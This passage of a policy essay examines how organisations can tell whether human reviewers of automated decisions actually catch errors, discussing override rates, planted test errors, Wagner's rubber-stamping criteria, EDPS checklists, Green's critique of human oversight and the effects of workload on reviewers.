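If half of the changes are mistakes, the reviewers catch only 5% of the software's errors. But if the software errs in 0.5% of cases, the same 50 changes could correct every error. The low override rate for VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, is as ambiguous as the rate for the Polish jobseeker profiles. An outside audit that the EDPS cites found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases.

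The organisation therefore has to measure the error rate separately. Appeals are a poor guide because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Laboratories have a better method. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) requires a second person to re-examine 10% of the smears that a screener called negative. An insurer could likewise have an independent doctor decide a random sample of refused claims again, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first doctor's decision.

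A required override rate would be a bad idea. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 recommendations were wrong, the law required a 5% override rate, and reviewers met it by reversing 500 recommendations at random. They would correct about 25 errors and make about 475 correct recommendations wrong, so the number of mistakes would rise from 500 to about 950.

Sources also interpret frequent overrides differently. Wagner expects a reviewer with real authority to disagree with the machine regularly. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that a system which needs frequent intervention is defective and shouldn't be in use. Both views make sense for a bad system, where reviewers should disagree often until somebody repairs or withdraws it. But if a system is very accurate, Wagner's test would wrongly count against careful reviewers who have little to correct.

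### Planting known errors

A *seeded error* is a case with a known mistake that an organisation places among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. This test avoids the main problem with override rates, which are hard to interpret without knowing how often the software errs in ordinary work.

If reviewers catch 20 of 200 seeded errors, their detection rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 15%. An organisation could hardly call that reliable checking. But if one reviewer catches two of only 20 seeded errors, the interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the organisation can conclude little about that person. A reviewer who handles 400 files a day, four of them seeded with an error, would take 50 working days to see 200 seeded errors.

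The detection rate also needs to be compared with how often the reviewer rejects correct recommendations. A reviewer who rejects a tenth of all recommendations at random will catch about a tenth of the seeded errors without reading anything. If the reviewer catches 10% of the errors but rejects only 0.5% of recommendations overall, they are distinguishing some errors from correct recommendations, but they still miss 90% of the errors.

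X-ray machines used for screening bags already insert fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tell the operator at once whether they spotted or missed one. The EDPS suggests similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions, partly because attention declines when real errors are rare. Its checklist includes recording how accurately and how quickly reviewers respond. The EDPS also says the checks must not harm the people whose cases are under review. An insurer would therefore have to use invented patients or intercept the refusal letters.

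Careful people also miss subtle errors, so an organisation that tests reviewers with planted errors should include some that anyone who opened the file would notice, such as medical notes that belong to a different patient. A reviewer who approves most of those files probably isn't opening them.

Smear screening offers some evidence against tests like these. Moriarty considers workload limits much more effective than the proficiency tests that screeners have to take, because the tests use unusually clear slides and people mainly get better at taking them. This objection applies less to planted errors that arrive unannounced during ordinary work. But an organisation that writes its own test has a reason to make it easy, so a regulator or outside auditor should choose the errors.

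### Authority, information and incentives

Wagner proposes minimum standards based on seven criteria for telling real human involvement from rubber-stamping. Time is listed first. The table adds records that could help an outsider check each criterion.

| Criterion | What suggests rubber-stamping | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Too little for the task | Caseloads and logs |
| Qualification | The reviewer lacks the skills the task needs | Job requirements and training records |
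| Liability | The reviewer takes the blame if the system fails | Contracts and disciplinary rules |
| Support | The reviewer gets little help with demanding or disturbing work | Staffing and counselling arrangements |
| Adaptation | The reviewer has to adapt to the system, instead of the reverse | Screen designs and instructions |
| Information | The reviewer can't see all the relevant facts | Access rights and screen records |
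| Agency | The reviewer can't change the result, or almost never does | Job descriptions and override records |

Wagner assesses review time relative to the task and doesn't set a minimum in seconds. The criteria also aren't weighted, so it isn't clear how a court should treat a well-trained doctor who has full access to the file but only 20 seconds to read it.

Liability is the least convincing criterion on its own, because a surgeon bears heavy liability for decisions that are undoubtedly human. Liability becomes useful evidence when the reviewer also has little power over the result, because the employer may then want a person there mainly to take the blame. Wagner also links liability to power, arguing that people with more agency should accept more liability.

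The EDPS builds on four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS stresses that the organisation shapes all four. It says staff who handled debt notices in Australia's Robodebt scheme could in theory have stopped wrong ones, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

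Training should include examples of the system's failures, since research suggests that seeing them reduces automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends this and adds that overriding the system should not hurt a reviewer's career when managers measure throughput. An employer could do this by excluding time spent on overrides from productivity figures.

The EDPS checklist is the closest thing to an official limit on review speed. It includes a question about whether reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift, but the organisation sets that maximum. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, so a claimant couldn't rely on it as law.

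### Do these tests make bad systems look acceptable?

Better tests of reviewers may not help if people can't do the job at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents that rely on human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly lack the ability that all three approaches depend on.

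Reviewers follow bad advice and reject good advice. London police officers who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were harsher when the defendant was Black. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explaining the algorithm's output can make people trust wrong answers more.

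Green's second objection is that officials may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise reject because they believe a person will catch its errors, and then blame that person when it fails. Detroit police, for example, arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Requiring officers to study each match for five minutes could have made such a system easier to defend.

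Before agencies use an algorithm, Green would require them to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval. If an algorithm needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

The best reply accepts most of this evidence but would require an organisation either to prove that its reviewers catch errors or to treat its decisions as automated. The organisation could no longer escape the rules on automated decisions by appointing a nominal reviewer. Planting errors in the cases reviewers see would provide the kind of evidence Green asks for.

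People's performance can also change. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and treats the possible gains from better design as an open question. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that effective oversight needs well-designed tools and processes, and ways to measure whether they work.

Laux, whose proposal the EDPS describes, assumes that overseers will sometimes be biased or careless. Under the proposal, organisations would rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions, publish the results of tests on overseers' performance, and answer for failures in court. This would keep human review while allowing for Green's evidence.

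Part of Green's objection still holds, because even perfect reviewers can't fix an unjust rule, such as Michigan's rule that a missing reply meant fraud. Calling a decision automated may not help much either, if the main safeguard is a right to ask for a human afterwards. Green points out that people who have already been harmed must then find out about the right and use it.

### What timing does to reviewers

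A workload limit can protect reviewers as well as the people they decide about. Before the United States limited slide workloads, some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 a day. Wagner describes low-paid social media moderators in the Philippines who handle thousands of posts a day, often with seconds for each. The EDPS notes that such work can expose moderators to graphic violence and child abuse, often without mental health support.

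An employer that logs every file to prove its staff are careful can use the same log to push them to work faster. Accurate timing is also a burden. In a comment to a federal advisory committee, the American Society for Cytotechnology (ASCT, 2012) asked for more accurate ways to record screening hours, because screeners also spend time on data entry and rest breaks. If the log ignores those breaks, a reviewer who takes none will look more careful than a colleague who rests.

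Planted errors add another kind of surveillance. They could make reviewers so anxious about missing one that they reject sound recommendations. The EDPS checklist would reduce some of the strain through "cool-down" periods after demanding decisions, and would have organisations look for the causes of a failure instead of a scapegoat. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of overseers' work an overlooked but critical part of the problem.

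A regulator can check a workload limit from a team's total cases and hours, without timing each person. But a patient who wants to know whether a doctor read her file needs that doctor's time record. The employer could keep such records for disputes and audits and promise not to use them for pay or discipline, which would also give reviewers less reason to leave a finished file open to reach the minimum time.
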